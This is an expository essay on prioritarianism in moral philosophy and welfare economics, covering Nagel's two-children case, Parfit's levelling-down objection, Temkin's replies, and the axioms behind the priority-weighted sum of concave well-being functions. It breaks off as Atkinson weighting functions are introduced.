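# Priority to the worse off, and whether an additive measure of outcomes can represent fairness

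## The question and the terms needed to state it

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It is a view about what makes one state of affairs better than another. Its main rival is utilitarianism, which counts only the total of benefits, so that a gain of a given size is worth the same whoever gets it. Some economists and a few philosophers had discussed the idea earlier, but *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) dates the start of the intensive philosophical debate to a 1991 lecture by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. The standard formula adjusts each person's well-being so that gains at low levels weigh more, then adds up the results. It is much less settled whether any sum of that kind can represent what people mean by a fair distribution.

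### Two children

Parfit's lecture opens with a case from *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children. The first is healthy and happy and loves sports and nature; the second has a painful handicap. The family must move either to an expensive city or to a semi-rural suburb. In the city, the second child could get special medical treatment and schooling, but the neighbourhood would be unpleasant and dangerous for the first. In the suburb, the first child could have a free and agreeable life. To make the case a test of equality, Nagel stipulates that the first child gains substantially more from the suburb than the second gains from the city. This is more plausible because the second child would also suffer from the family's lower standard of living in the city, and the treatment there would relieve the child's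 misery without bringing happiness. The family has nothing left over to compensate whichever child loses.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, put figures on the choice:

| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suburb gives the first child 5 more and leaves the second child 1 worse off, so the suburb has the larger sum. Nagel judges that it is more urgent to benefit the second child, even by the smaller amount, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency. Parfit explains this judgement by holding that a unit of benefit counts for more for someone at 9 than for someone at 20.

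Nagel then adds a third child, as happy and healthy as the first. If this child's levels match the first child's, the suburb's lead in the total grows from 4 to 9. Yet Nagel thinks the urgency of helping the second child stays essentially the same. This judgment already conflicts with adding, because the third child's term changes the sum, although Nagel then concedes that no plausible theory can ignore the numbers of people altogether.

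Parfit asks the reader to treat each extra unit in the figures as a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The benefits can be better health, a longer life or an education, as well as pleasures. The units cannot be money or any other resource, because the same sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

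Newcomers most often go wrong on this last point. Suppose £1,000 raises a poor person's well-being by 4 and a rich person's by 1. If we simply add up well-being, it is already better to give the money to the poor person, since 4 is more than 1, and we don't need to give priority to anyone. For that reason, Nagel classes this argument from diminishing usefulness as non-egalitarian.

This argument is also shaky. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome recalls that the economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou used it to show that utilitarianism favours equality, and objects that they assumed, without saying so, that everyone turns wealth into well-being at the same rate. Francis Edgeworth, another utilitarian economist, had seen that some people get more out of wealth than others do, in which case concentrating wealth on them raises total well-being. Nagel's second child, who is both badly off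 and hard to help, would lose out for this reason. Priority to the worse off is a claim about what to do after the measure of well-being has already accounted for how much different people benefit from resources.

The scale therefore has to show both who is better off than whom and how the size of one person's gain compares with the size of another's. Parfit warns that figures like 20 and 9 suggest a precision that well-being does not have even in principle. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks the more radical question of whether well-being is the kind of thing that can be summed across people at all. Nagel's case needs only a rough comparison between a large gain to one child and a small gain to another who is much worse off.

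### Outcomes, objectives and prospects

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described fully enough to fix everyone's well-being and anything else that is to count. The *distribution* in an outcome is the list of well-being levels, one for each person, so that the move to the city yields (20, 10). An *objective* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with the highest number marking the option to choose. For a population of N people, the utilitarian objective is

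total(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x),

where w₁(x) is the first person's level in outcome x, and so on down the list. A score of this type is *additive across people*: it has one term for each person, and each term depends on that person's level and nobody else's. The prioritarian score is additive in the same sense, because prioritarians apply their weighting function to each level separately before they add.

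*Equality versus Priority* (Broome, 2015) explains that an objective represents a moral view if it gives one distribution a higher number than another exactly when the view holds the first to be better, and gives them equal numbers when the view holds them to be equally good. As long as the outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing every total with its square root would not change the ranking.

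Choices are rarely certain, of course. Suppose the treatment in the city has an even chance of working. If it works the second child reaches 14, and if it fails the child stays at 6. Moving to the city is then a *prospect*, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The *expected value* of a prospect is the average of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

p₁V(x₁) + p₂V(x₂) + … + p_kV(x_k).

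The second child's expected well-being is ½ × 14 + ½ × 6 = 10, which is Parfit's figure. The total for the two children is now either 34 or 26, and the expected total is 30.

Two objectives can rank every outcome the same way and still differ on what to do under risk, so the order of the numbers is not enough to compare prospects. For example, the risky move has the same expected total as a move that gives a total of 30 for sure. But the average of the square roots of 34 and 26 is about 5.465, and the square root of 30 is about 5.477, so the safe option is better by the square-root objective.

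(Economists reserve the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where the probabilities come with the problem, and speak of "uncertainty" where they do not, as with a horse race; Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, show that some central results hold for the first and fail for the second. The treatment, with its stated even chance, is a case of risk.)

### Five conditions on a ranking

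Most arguments about these objectives rely on a few conditions that a ranking of outcomes may meet. The examples with four people come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

According to the *Pareto* principle, one outcome is better than another if nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off. So (20, 11) is better than (20, 10). According to a companion condition, *Pareto indifference*, two outcomes are equally good if each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other. This implies that only people's well-being can make a moral difference between outcomes, which many ideas about fairness deny.

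*Anonymity*: it makes no difference who occupies which level. (20, 10) and (10, 20) are equally good.

Under the *Pigou–Dalton* condition, an outcome gets better when a fixed amount of well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off person and the gap between them shrinks. For example, moving 3 units from the first person in (10, 2, 25, 5) to the second gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which is better under this condition. Both lists add up to 42, so they are equally good by the plain sum. Pigou–Dalton is the only one of the five conditions that the plain sum fails, and it is the usual way to define "priority to the worse off" precisely.

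Pigou–Dalton is too weak to settle Nagel's case, because there one child loses five times what the other gains. Pigou–Dalton implies that (24, 10) is better than the suburb's (25, 9), and Pareto implies that (24, 10) is better than the city's (20, 10), but neither implies anything about the city against the suburb. Comparing those two requires deciding how *much* priority the worse off should get.

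*Separability* requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the levels of people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Compare (5, 5, 5, 5) with (10, 3, 5, 5). The choice affects only the first two people, so under separability anyone who prefers the first outcome must also prefer (5, 5, 80, 30) to (10, 3, 80, 30). The plain sum satisfies separability too, but it ranks the second outcome higher in both pairs, by 23 to 20 and by 123 to 120. Someone who cares about equality as such has reason to object to separability. Choosing (5, 5, 5, 5) preserves perfect equality among four people, whereas in the second pair there is great inequality whichever outcome one chooses. It does not seem confused to care about preserving perfect equality and to let that decide the first choice.

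*Continuity* is the condition that very small changes in people's levels do not overturn a strict ranking. If (1, 9, 12, 15) is better than (1, 7, 50, 100), it should remain better when everyone in it loses a sufficiently small amount. A rule that ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person, and uses the second worst off only to break ties, violates this condition. It ranks the first list higher because the worst-off people tie at 1 and 9 is more than 7. But if everyone in the first list loses a thousandth of a unit, the worst-off person there falls to 0.999 and the rule ranks the second list higher.

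### Where good falls

"Adding up well-being" can mean at least three things, which Broome distinguishes in *Weighing Goods* (2017, first published in 1991) by describing good as occurring at *locations*. People are locations, because some good comes to you and some to me. Times are also locations, because good comes at different times. The third kind of location is a possible state of the world, in which things may go well or badly. For instance, we do not know whether our behaviour will warm the planet by one degree, two or five, and each of these possibilities is a separate location.

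The move to the city can serve as an illustration if we divide each child's life into two periods and invent levels that fit the figures already given:

| | Works: childhood | Works: adulthood | Fails: childhood | Fails: adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Second child | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Each cell is one location of good, which is a person at a time in a state of the world. Adding across times gives the second child 4 + 10 = 14 if the treatment works. Adding across people gives the family 20 + 14 = 34 in that state. Adding across states, with each weighted by its probability, gives the second child 10. Adding in all three directions gives 30, whatever the order.

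The three operations need different defences. When we add across people, every term is somebody's actual life. When we take an expectation across states, only one state will come about, so the second child will live at 14 or at 6, never at the expected 10. When we add across time, the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain.

As Broome reports it, John Rawls complained that utilitarianism takes a principle that is reasonable for one person planning a life and applies it to a whole society, where a gain to you does not compensate me for a loss. Nagel doubts that this complaint is enough to justify equality. He argues that the possibility of compensation within a life is a reason to treat whole lives as the units of distribution, but that it does not by itself settle how to weigh one life against another.

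A separate argument supports taking whole lives as the units. In *The value of living longer*, Broome compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all at the same constant level, but in one population each person lives twice as long. The two populations look the same at any moment, so anyone who values each moment separately and then combines the results must call them equally good. So must a "complete utilitarian", Broome's name for someone who adds up all well-being across people and times. Broome finds this hard to believe, since long lives seem better than short ones. The argument rests on that intuition, which Broome allows a hard-headed opponent could reject. In practice, prioritarians usually take whole lives as the units too, giving weight to levels of lifetime well-being.

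One can accept adding across states but reject adding across people. For example, a rule might score each outcome by the level of its worst-off person and then take the expectation, which for the city is ½ × 14 + ½ × 6 = 10. The order of weighting and averaging doesn't matter for the plain sum, but it can once the worse off get extra weight. One must then decide whether to weight the second child's expected level of 10 or the levels of 14 and 6 that might result.

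### Two questions about fairness

Asking whether an additive measure can represent fairness raises two questions. One is whether an additive score can include a concern for distribution, and the answer depends on the concern. Someone may be troubled that the second child is at 9 in the suburb, and a term for that child can reflect this because it concerns only one person's level. Someone else may be troubled by the gap of 16 between the children, which no term that depends on a single child's level can reflect. Broome uses this difference to distinguish prioritarianism, whose value function is additively separable, from egalitarianism, whose value function is not.

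The other question is whether any score of outcomes, additive or not, can reflect a concern for how a distribution *comes about*. Parfit sets this concern aside at the start by assuming cases in which nobody deserves more than anyone else or has a prior entitlement, but he also mentions that justice may require a fair lottery when a good cannot be divided, which brings the concern back. Suppose two equally sick children need the one free place in a clinic, which would raise either of them from 5 to 10. An official could give it to a friend's child, or toss a coin that the same child wins. Either way the distribution is (10, 5), and by Pareto indifference the two outcomes are equally good. Giving more weight to low levels or measuring the gap does not help, because every objective that depends only on the list of levels gives both cases the same value.

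One reply is to include more in the outcome than a list of well-being levels. Broome points out that one consequence of breaking a promise is that you have broken a promise, so a theory that looks only at consequences can still count the breach as bad. Similarly, the official's favouritism could be part of the outcome and lower its score. The objective would still determine which option to choose, but the description of an outcome would include things other than levels of well-being. Another reply is to leave the score alone and treat fairness as a limit on what people may do in pursuit of good outcomes, which is roughly how Nagel understands rights. This keeps the description simple but gives up the idea that the best-scoring option is always the one to choose.

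## Parfit's priority views and the case against valuing equality itself

An additive score has no term for the gap between two people, which is a defect only if the gap itself is bad, beyond the fact that one of them is badly off. In his 1991 Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, Parfit asked whether people who call themselves egalitarians believe that the gap itself is bad, and suggested that many of them hold a different view.

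### Two kinds of egalitarian

Parfit reserves "egalitarian" for people who care about everyone being equally well off, rather than about equal rights or equality before the law. *Telic* (short for "teleological") egalitarians believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians believe that we should sometimes aim for equality, but for some other moral reason, usually justice. For instance, if we give a good to some people, fairness may require us to give it to everyone. On the deontic view, the injustice lies in how somebody brought the inequality about and not, strictly speaking, in the resulting state of affairs.

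Telic and deontic egalitarians disagree about inequalities for which nobody is to blame. Some people are born healthier or more talented than others. Many telic egalitarians think this is bad even though nobody could have prevented it, whereas deontic egalitarians see nothing to regret, bad effects aside. Suppose that we are about to hand out resources in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them. Someone who wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism has no such reason, because the unequal shares did not result from favouritism. Deontic views also tend to cover fewer people. Many are based on reciprocity and require equal shares only for those who help to produce a good, or only for members of one community, although the greatest inequalities are global.

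A ranking of outcomes can express the telic view directly, whereas the deontic view is a concern for how a distribution comes about.

It would be odd to care about equality alone. A *pure* egalitarian would see nothing to choose between everyone being well off and everyone being equally badly off. *Pluralist* egalitarians also think it better if people are better off, and they weigh the two values against each other. Parfit compares three outcomes:

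| | Half the people | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 199 | 200 | 199.5 |
| C | 101 | 200 | 150.5 |

A pure egalitarian would rank A best, and a utilitarian would rank it worst. Most pluralists would rank it below B and above C, because B has only slightly less equality than A and much more well-being, while C has much less equality and only half a unit more well-being on average. Parfit thinks pluralists have no principled way to set the rate of exchange between equality and well-being. For example, it may be hard to say whether an outcome with half the people at 200 and the rest somewhere between 120 and 150 is worse than one with everyone at 150.

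Inequality can also have bad effects, such as envy, conflict, and some people's power over others. Utilitarians object to those effects too, so Parfit needed a case without them. In his *Divided World*, the two halves of humanity do not know that the other half exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. Anyone who prefers the second outcome, despite its lower average, cannot appeal to envy. A telic egalitarian will say that the inequality is bad in itself. One could hold that inequality is bad in itself only between groups in contact, but Parfit replies that this would be a strange coincidence, because those are the cases in which inequality has its usual bad effects.

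The philosopher Richard Norman said he did not know how to judge such an example once it leaves out the social setting in which people usually discuss equality. In *Equality and Priority*, a shortened version of the lecture, Parfit (1997) answers that we can. He says the unequal world is clearly better than one with half at 100 and half at 50, and clearly worse than one with everyone at 200. Both claims are true, but the Pareto principle already settles them, since in each comparison some people gain and nobody loses. They do not show that we have a firm view about giving up average well-being for equality between strangers, which is what puzzled Norman.

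### Levelling down

Suppose a natural disaster makes the better-off people as badly off as everyone else. The disaster is worse for some people and better for nobody, but it removes the inequality. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster is therefore in one way a change for the better. By the same reasoning, it would be in one way better if we blinded everyone who can see, without helping a single blind person. Many people find this absurd. Parfit named this the *levelling-down objection*, but Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, traces it to Robert Nozick, Antony Flew and several others.

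Levelling down benefits no one, so the objection to it differs from the objection that egalitarians would have to take eyes from the sighted and give them to the blind. Parfit imagines that all children are born as twins, one of them blind, and that surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted baby into its sibling. He is inclined to defend this policy, which would be much better for the children who would otherwise be blind.

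Pluralists can reply that they would never recommend levelling down, because they care about well-being too. Parfit distinguishes strong egalitarians from moderate ones. Strong egalitarians think that a rise in inequality sometimes makes an outcome worse overall even though some people gain and nobody loses, so they reject the Pareto principle. Moderate egalitarians accept the principle, so they agree that half the people at 100 and half at 200 is better than everyone at 100. Equality can still affect their overall judgments, because they can hold that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, even though the average is higher, at 135.

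Moderates and their critics agree, then, that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues that the objection still matters for moderates because a moral theory can be wrong about its reasons even when its verdicts are right. If everyone went blind, moderates would have to say that this was good in one way, though the losses outweighed that good. The objection is that it would not be good in any way.

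An egalitarian could reply that inequality is bad *for* the people who are worse off, so levelling down does benefit someone. This claim would have to hold in the Divided World. Before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, the existence of better-off people in America would have made life worse for Europeans who had never heard of them, and a famine in America would have made those Europeans better off. Parfit does not believe this about well-being, though he notes that Broome takes a contrary view. Parfit adds that the claim would not fully answer the levelling down objection, because a disaster might make everyone equal by making everyone worse off.

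Even so, Parfit does not think the objection is decisive. He concedes that it is not absurd to say that equal misery is in one way better. But he finds the objection strong enough to justify looking for another basis for egalitarian conclusions.

### The Priority View

Parfit's alternative is prioritarianism, which he calls the *Priority View*. Egalitarians and prioritarians both favour benefits to the worse off, egalitarians because these reduce inequality and prioritarians because a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is at a lower absolute level. For prioritarians, the benefit would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if there were nobody lower down.

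This gives a new reason for preferring equality in the Divided World. If everyone moves to 145, the half at 100 gain 45 each and the half at 200 lose 55 each. The losses are larger, but a prioritarian can hold that the gains count for more because they go to people who are worse off. This reason applies even if the two groups have no connection with each other. Levelling down consists only of losses, so a prioritarian has no reason to welcome it in any way.

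Parfit suspects that Nagel was a prioritarian without knowing it. If helping the second child would be just as urgent without a healthy sibling, the urgency does not come from the inequality between the children. Norman, similarly, explained extra help for ill or disabled people as an attempt to give everyone an equally worthwhile life. Parfit points out that levelling down could also achieve that, and thinks Norman's position would be better without the word "equally". He does not think every egalitarian view can be restated so easily in prioritarian terms. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, he meant the disadvantage of being worse off than others, which only equality can eliminate.

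On the Priority View, Parfit says, well-being has "diminishing marginal moral importance", much as money has diminishing usefulness. Edgeworth's exceptions to the rule about money do not apply to the prioritarian rule, which is a moral claim and does not depend on how people respond to resources. In both arguments equality is only a means. Defenders of the Priority View also do not have to answer the hard question of how bad different patterns of inequality are. Like pluralist egalitarians, though, they must rely on judgement to set the rate of exchange.

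Parfit credited several earlier writers with similar ideas, including Thomas Scanlon, Joseph Raz, Harry Frankfurt and Dennis McKerlie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites 1983 discussions by Paul Weirich and by Larry Temkin, who is now the best-known defender of equality against Parfit's objection.

### Whose level, and when

The Priority View has a telic form, about which outcomes are better, and a deontic form, which is only about what we ought to do. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, doubts that the deontic form has any advantage over deontic egalitarianism. Deontic egalitarians also favour the worse off, and they too escape the levelling-down objection because they do not regard inequality as bad in itself. Parfit worried that their view covers too few cases, but Weber thinks the same worry applies to deontic priority. If Weber is right, the distinctive case for priority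 depends on its telic form.

Anyone who accepts that form still has to choose which level of well-being counts. In his 2012 paper, Parfit distinguishes *whole-life* prioritarians, who consider how well someone's life goes overall, from *temporal* prioritarians, who consider how well off the person is when they receive the benefit. *Double* prioritarians count both. Suppose that Ruth is suffering and Jane is happy, and that we can either reduce Ruth's suffering or give Jane a slightly greater benefit.

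- Ruth may be worse off than Jane both now and in her life as a whole. All prioritarians would then help Ruth.
- If Ruth is worse off now but has the better life overall, whole-life prioritarians would help Jane and temporal prioritarians would help Ruth. Double prioritarians would have to compare the size of the two gaps.
- In the last version their lives are equally good. Ruth is in great pain from the freezing wind on a summit that she has just climbed, but her sense of achievement and the view make her better off than Jane even now. Someone who would still relieve Ruth's pain first is giving priority to suffering, and not to the worse off in either sense.

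Broome's idea of locations of good helps to show how much depends on this choice, because the unit decides where distribution matters. Take two people whose lives each have two halves, and add the halves to get the lifetime level:

| | Ann's life | Ben's life | Lifetime levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1, then 9 | 9, then 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Fixed ranks | 1, then 1 | 9, then 9 | 2 and 18 |
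| Steady lives | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 10 and 10 |

Whole-life prioritarians rank steady lives and taking turns equally and put fixed ranks last. Temporal prioritarians prefer steady lives, but they treat taking turns and fixed ranks as equal, because the same four levels occur in both. For them it makes no difference whether the two bad periods fall in one life or in two. Anyone who thinks Ann has a complaint under fixed ranks will find that hard to accept. A double prioritarian can put steady lives first, taking turns second and fixed ranks last.

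The choice of unit also affects one of Parfit's arguments for priority. Two of his critics, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, proposed testing the Priority View on imagined worlds where no inequality could arise (their main objections concern risk, and Parfit answers those separately). Parfit responded with two hells. In Hell One, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In Hell Two, a billion people each suffer agony for one minute. The total is larger in Hell Two, at about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks it clear that Hell One is worse. Neither world contains inequality, so egalitarians cannot appeal to it to explain this. Prioritarians can explain it, because each of the fifteen is so much worse off. The priority need not be strong. It is enough if a minute of agony in one of the long lives counts on average about 1.27 times as much as a minute in Hell Two.

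This explanation works only if lifetime levels count. For a purely temporal prioritarian, every minute of agony is equally bad in both worlds, and Hell Two contains more such minutes. A utilitarian could also resist the argument by denying that a century of agony is only as bad for the sufferer as the sum of its minutes. If it is sufficiently worse, Hell One contains more ill-being, and we can explain the judgement without priority. The example is still awkward for someone who believes only in equality and total well-being and measures suffering by the minute.

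### Temkin's defence: equality as fairness

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, accepts that equality has value in itself and identifies that value with *comparative fairness*. He argues that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Inequality that people deserve is not unfair, and so not bad. A criminal who could have lived as well as other citizens but freely chose crime has no complaint of unfairness, and neither do parents who freely make sacrifices so that their children will be better off than they were.

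Temkin rejects the common charge that egalitarians are merely envious. Some people feel guilty about their own good fortune, he argues, and their guilt can hardly be envy. We can also think it unfair that an ancient clan leader lived better than the rest of the clan, even though we are much better off than any of them. Temkin adds that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, for whom fairness is one ideal among several.

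On this account, prioritarianism is not a kind of egalitarianism. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin imagines that some people rise from 20 to 2,000 while others rise from 10 to 1,000. Many would call this an improvement overall, but the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000, and Temkin finds it hard to deny that the inequality is worse. A prioritarian has no reason to regret the larger gap, and cannot easily explain why well-off people might be ashamed of doing so well while others do badly. By prioritarian standards, their only regret about their own position should be that it is not even better. Temkin (2003) concludes in *Equality, Priority or What?* that priority is no substitute for equality, and uses a case about an asteroid to argue that how well off unaffected people are can matter.

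Temkin then traces the levelling-down objection to a principle he calls the *Slogan*, which holds that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect if there is nobody for whom it is better or worse in any respect. Without the words "in any respect", the principle would not conflict with moderate egalitarianism. Temkin thinks that people rely on the Slogan far more often than they notice. For example, Nozick asks who could complain if spectators each freely pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, since third parties keep everything they had. Temkin argues that much of the question's force comes from the assumption that what is worse for nobody cannot be bad.

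The attack on the Slogan has three parts. One uses Parfit's own *non-identity problem*. A woman could conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would be happy. It seems worse if she does not wait, but it is not worse for the first child, who would otherwise never have existed, or for the second, who never exists.

Temkin also appeals to *proportional justice*, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. If sinners fare better than saints, many people would see something good in making the sinners worse off, even though this helps no saint. Lastly, Temkin considers the main theories of what is good for a person, which locate it in mental states, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of objective goods. He argues that no plausible version of these theories supports the conclusions that people draw from the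 Slogan.

Temkin accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is blind, because the inequality is unfair. Critics find this absurd. Temkin does not think it justifies blinding anyone, since other things matter more.

If proportional justice is a genuine ideal, the Slogan is false, but Parfit never relied on the Slogan. In 1997 he judged that the Slogan was less plausible than the levelling-down objection and could not be used to strengthen it. In 2012 he allowed that punishing wrongdoers, telling the truth or keeping a promise might be good even when it benefits nobody. The objection requires only that it is in no way good when misfortune makes everyone equally badly off. Temkin replies that without the Slogan there is little principled basis for denying that undeserved inequality is unfair and that unfairness is bad. The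 two sides then have different intuitions about the same case, and refuting the Slogan does not show which side is right.

### The prioritarian answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Nils Holtug's replies to Temkin. Holtug tries to support the intuition without the Slogan. An outcome with levels (1, 1, 5, 5) has smaller gaps than one with (3, 7, 10, 15), but everybody is worse off in it, including the people at the bottom. If we care about distribution because we care about the worse off, it is strange to call the first outcome better in any distributive respect. Temkin could answer that fairness is distinct from concern for the worse off, so the example mainly appeals to people who already doubt this distinction.

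Holtug also offers a repaired version of the Slogan. On the original version, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The *wide* version requires only that either outcome, if it came about, would contain someone for whom the first outcome was better. If the woman waits, there will be a happy child, and Holtug holds that existing is better for that child than never existing, so waiting can be called better. In levelling-down cases the same people exist either way and none of them gains, so the wide version still rules out any improvement. It relies on the controversial assumption, which Broome among others rejects, that existence can be better for someone than never existing. The saints and sinners exist in both outcomes, so the repair makes no difference to their case, and a prioritarian who relies on it must still explain away proportional justice. Marc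 Ramsay defends the original Slogan and argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights all make sense in terms of how people fare, whereas equality of outcome does not.

Matthew Adler instead ranks outcomes by the claims people have *across* them. Each person has a claim to whichever of two outcomes is better for that person, and no claim if they are equally good for that person. The sighted therefore have claims against being blinded, and the blind have no claim either way. Nobody has a claim to the levelled-down outcome, so nothing counts in its favour. The framework also supports the Pigou–Dalton condition. Suppose a transfer of the kind it covers would move well-being from Iris to Juan, who is worse off. They have equal amounts at stake, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of a claim, it must make Juan's claim stronger.

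For Temkin, by contrast, people have complaints about being worse off than others *within* the same outcome. On his view, something improves when everyone goes blind, because those who were already blind lose a complaint. Adler's framework shows where the two disagree. A badly-off person may object that their own life could have gone better, or that others are doing better. Someone who takes the second kind of objection seriously will not accept Adler's starting point, so the framework gives prioritarians a clear rationale but does not refute Temkin.

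### Why the weighting needs care

Some philosophers think the levelling-down objection also applies to prioritarianism. Ingmar Persson observes that levelling down removes the benefits with the least moral value, those that went to the better off, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. Weber replies that prioritarians care about the total, not the average. A disaster might also raise the population's average height, but nobody would say that prioritarians must therefore welcome the disaster in one respect.

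Campbell Brown argues that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were that the only difference between them. Prioritarians prefer an equal distribution of a fixed total to an unequal one, so by this test they must call the levelled-down outcome better in respect of equality. Weber answers that prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake. This reply works only if we can distinguish how a theory ranks outcomes from the reasons for that ranking, but Parfit's original objection to moderate egalitarians relies on the same distinction.

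Weber finds a more instructive danger in the wording of the Priority View. Suppose that we multiply a person's whole gain or loss by a factor that depends on where the person starts. For example, let the factor be one divided by the starting level, and consider four people in these three outcomes, whose figures are invented to fit Weber's pattern:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
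| Start | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| End | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the move from start to middle, the first two people lose 2 units each and the third loses 1. Each of these three losses counts as ½, for a total of 1.5. The fourth person gains 6 units, which count as 3, so the gain outweighs the losses. In the move from middle to end, the third person's gain counts as 1, and the fourth person's loss of 6 units counts as only 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Each step is an improvement, so the end must be better than the start, even though the end is just the start levelled down.

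The same six units count for 3 when the fourth person gains them but for 0.75 when that person loses them. To avoid this mismatch, we have to weight each small part of a gain or loss according to the level at which it occurs. If the weight is still one divided by the level, every doubling of a person's level adds the same amount of value. If we set that amount at 1 and the value of level 1 at 0, levels 2, 4 and 8 are worth 1, 2 and 3. The starting outcome then scores 6, the middle one 5 and the final one 4, and no sequence of steps can make levelling down an improvement.

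## How the priority-weighted sum works

If every small part of a gain has a weight that depends only on the level at which it falls, then it no longer matters by what route a person reached a level. A rise from 2 to 8 adds the same amount in one step as in six. We can therefore attach one number g(w) to each level w, namely the accumulated weight of the well-being between some fixed starting level and w, and score an outcome by adding these numbers:

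priority(x) = g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(w_N(x)).

The weight on a small gain is the slope of g. The function g has to be *strictly increasing*, so that every gain raises the sum, and *strictly concave*, meaning that its slope falls as w rises. In the last example, g was the base-2 logarithm.

The formula comes from economics. As Adler and Norheim (2022) recount in the *Introduction* to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, economists have added up concave functions of well-being since the 1970s, in work on taxation and the measurement of inequality. They treated the sum as one kind of *social welfare function*, a rule for ranking lists of well-being levels. Parfit's lecture does not contain the formula, but philosophers later adopted it as the usual statement of his view.

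### Why this formula

Concavity is what makes the sum satisfy the Pigou–Dalton condition. Suppose one person is at level L and another at a higher level H, and an amount d moves from the second person to the first. The gap shrinks as long as d is smaller than H − L. Write t for the fraction d/(H − L). Each new level is then a mixture of the two old ones:

L + d = (1 − t)L + tH

H − d = tL + (1 − t)H

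For a strictly concave function, the value of a mixture is greater than the same mixture of the values, so

g(L + d) > (1 − t)g(L) + t·g(H)

g(H − d) > t·g(L) + (1 − t)g(H).

The right-hand sides add up to g(L) + g(H), so the transfer raises the score. If g is the square root, moving 3 units from the first person to the second in (10, 2, 25, 5) raises the score from about 11.81 to about 12.12.

A result reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why to use a sum rather than another formula that might have the same property. Any ranking that meets both Pareto conditions, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity must be the ranking given by a sum of g(w), for some strictly increasing and strictly concave g. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) prove the main part for populations of three or more in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, and their proof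 shows what each condition contributes.

By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, continuity guarantees that some continuous function f of the whole list of levels represents the ranking. The Pareto principle makes f increasing in each person's level, and anonymity makes it symmetric. Separability does most of the work. It implies that every group of people has a ranking of its own, whatever the levels of everyone else, and these groups overlap: the first and second persons form one, the second and third another. A theorem of W. M. Gorman shows that f must then have the form

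f = H(g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂) + … + g_N(w_N)),

where H is increasing. H changes the numbers but not their order, so we can drop it, and symmetry lets us use the same g for everyone. Pigou–Dalton then fixes the shape of g. If two people at L and H both move to the midpoint, the score must rise, so 2g((L + H)/2) is greater than g(L) + g(H). For a continuous function, that is enough for strict concavity.

The restriction to three or more people matters because separability adds nothing to the Pareto principle when there are only two. If one of them is unaffected, the other's gain or loss settles the ranking. A two-person rule that counts the lower level twice and the higher level once meets every condition on the list, but no sum of g(w) can reproduce it. To match the rule, the sum would have to count a small gain at level 1 twice as much as one at level 2, and a small gain at level 2 twice as much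 as one at level 3. It would then count a gain at level 1 four times as much as one at level 3, but the rule counts it only twice as much.

The result is only as persuasive as separability, which someone who cares about preserving perfect equality already has a reason to reject. Blackorby and colleagues therefore look for weaker assumptions that still yield the sum. One concerns people whose lives are over and whose dates of birth, lengths of life and lifetime well-being are the same in both outcomes. It requires that the ranking not depend on how well those people lived. In a model that records when each person lives, this restricted form of separability is enough to derive the sum. Many people who think that inequality among contemporaries matters would still find it odd to check how medieval peasants fared before choosing a health policy. But they should be wary of accepting this assumption,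 since the additive formula then applies to contemporaries as well.

Dropping a condition allows rules other than the plain sum. *Leximin*, which compares outcomes by how the worst-off person fares and breaks ties by the next worst off, violates only continuity. Rank-weighted sums, in which a person's weight depends on their position in the order from worst off to best off, violate only separability.

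### Two families of weighting functions

Many different functions g satisfy the conditions, so prioritarianism is a family of rankings. The family ranges from the plain sum, as a limit, to something close to leximin. Most people who apply prioritarianism use one of two subfamilies, each with a single parameter.

The *Atkinson* functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, are

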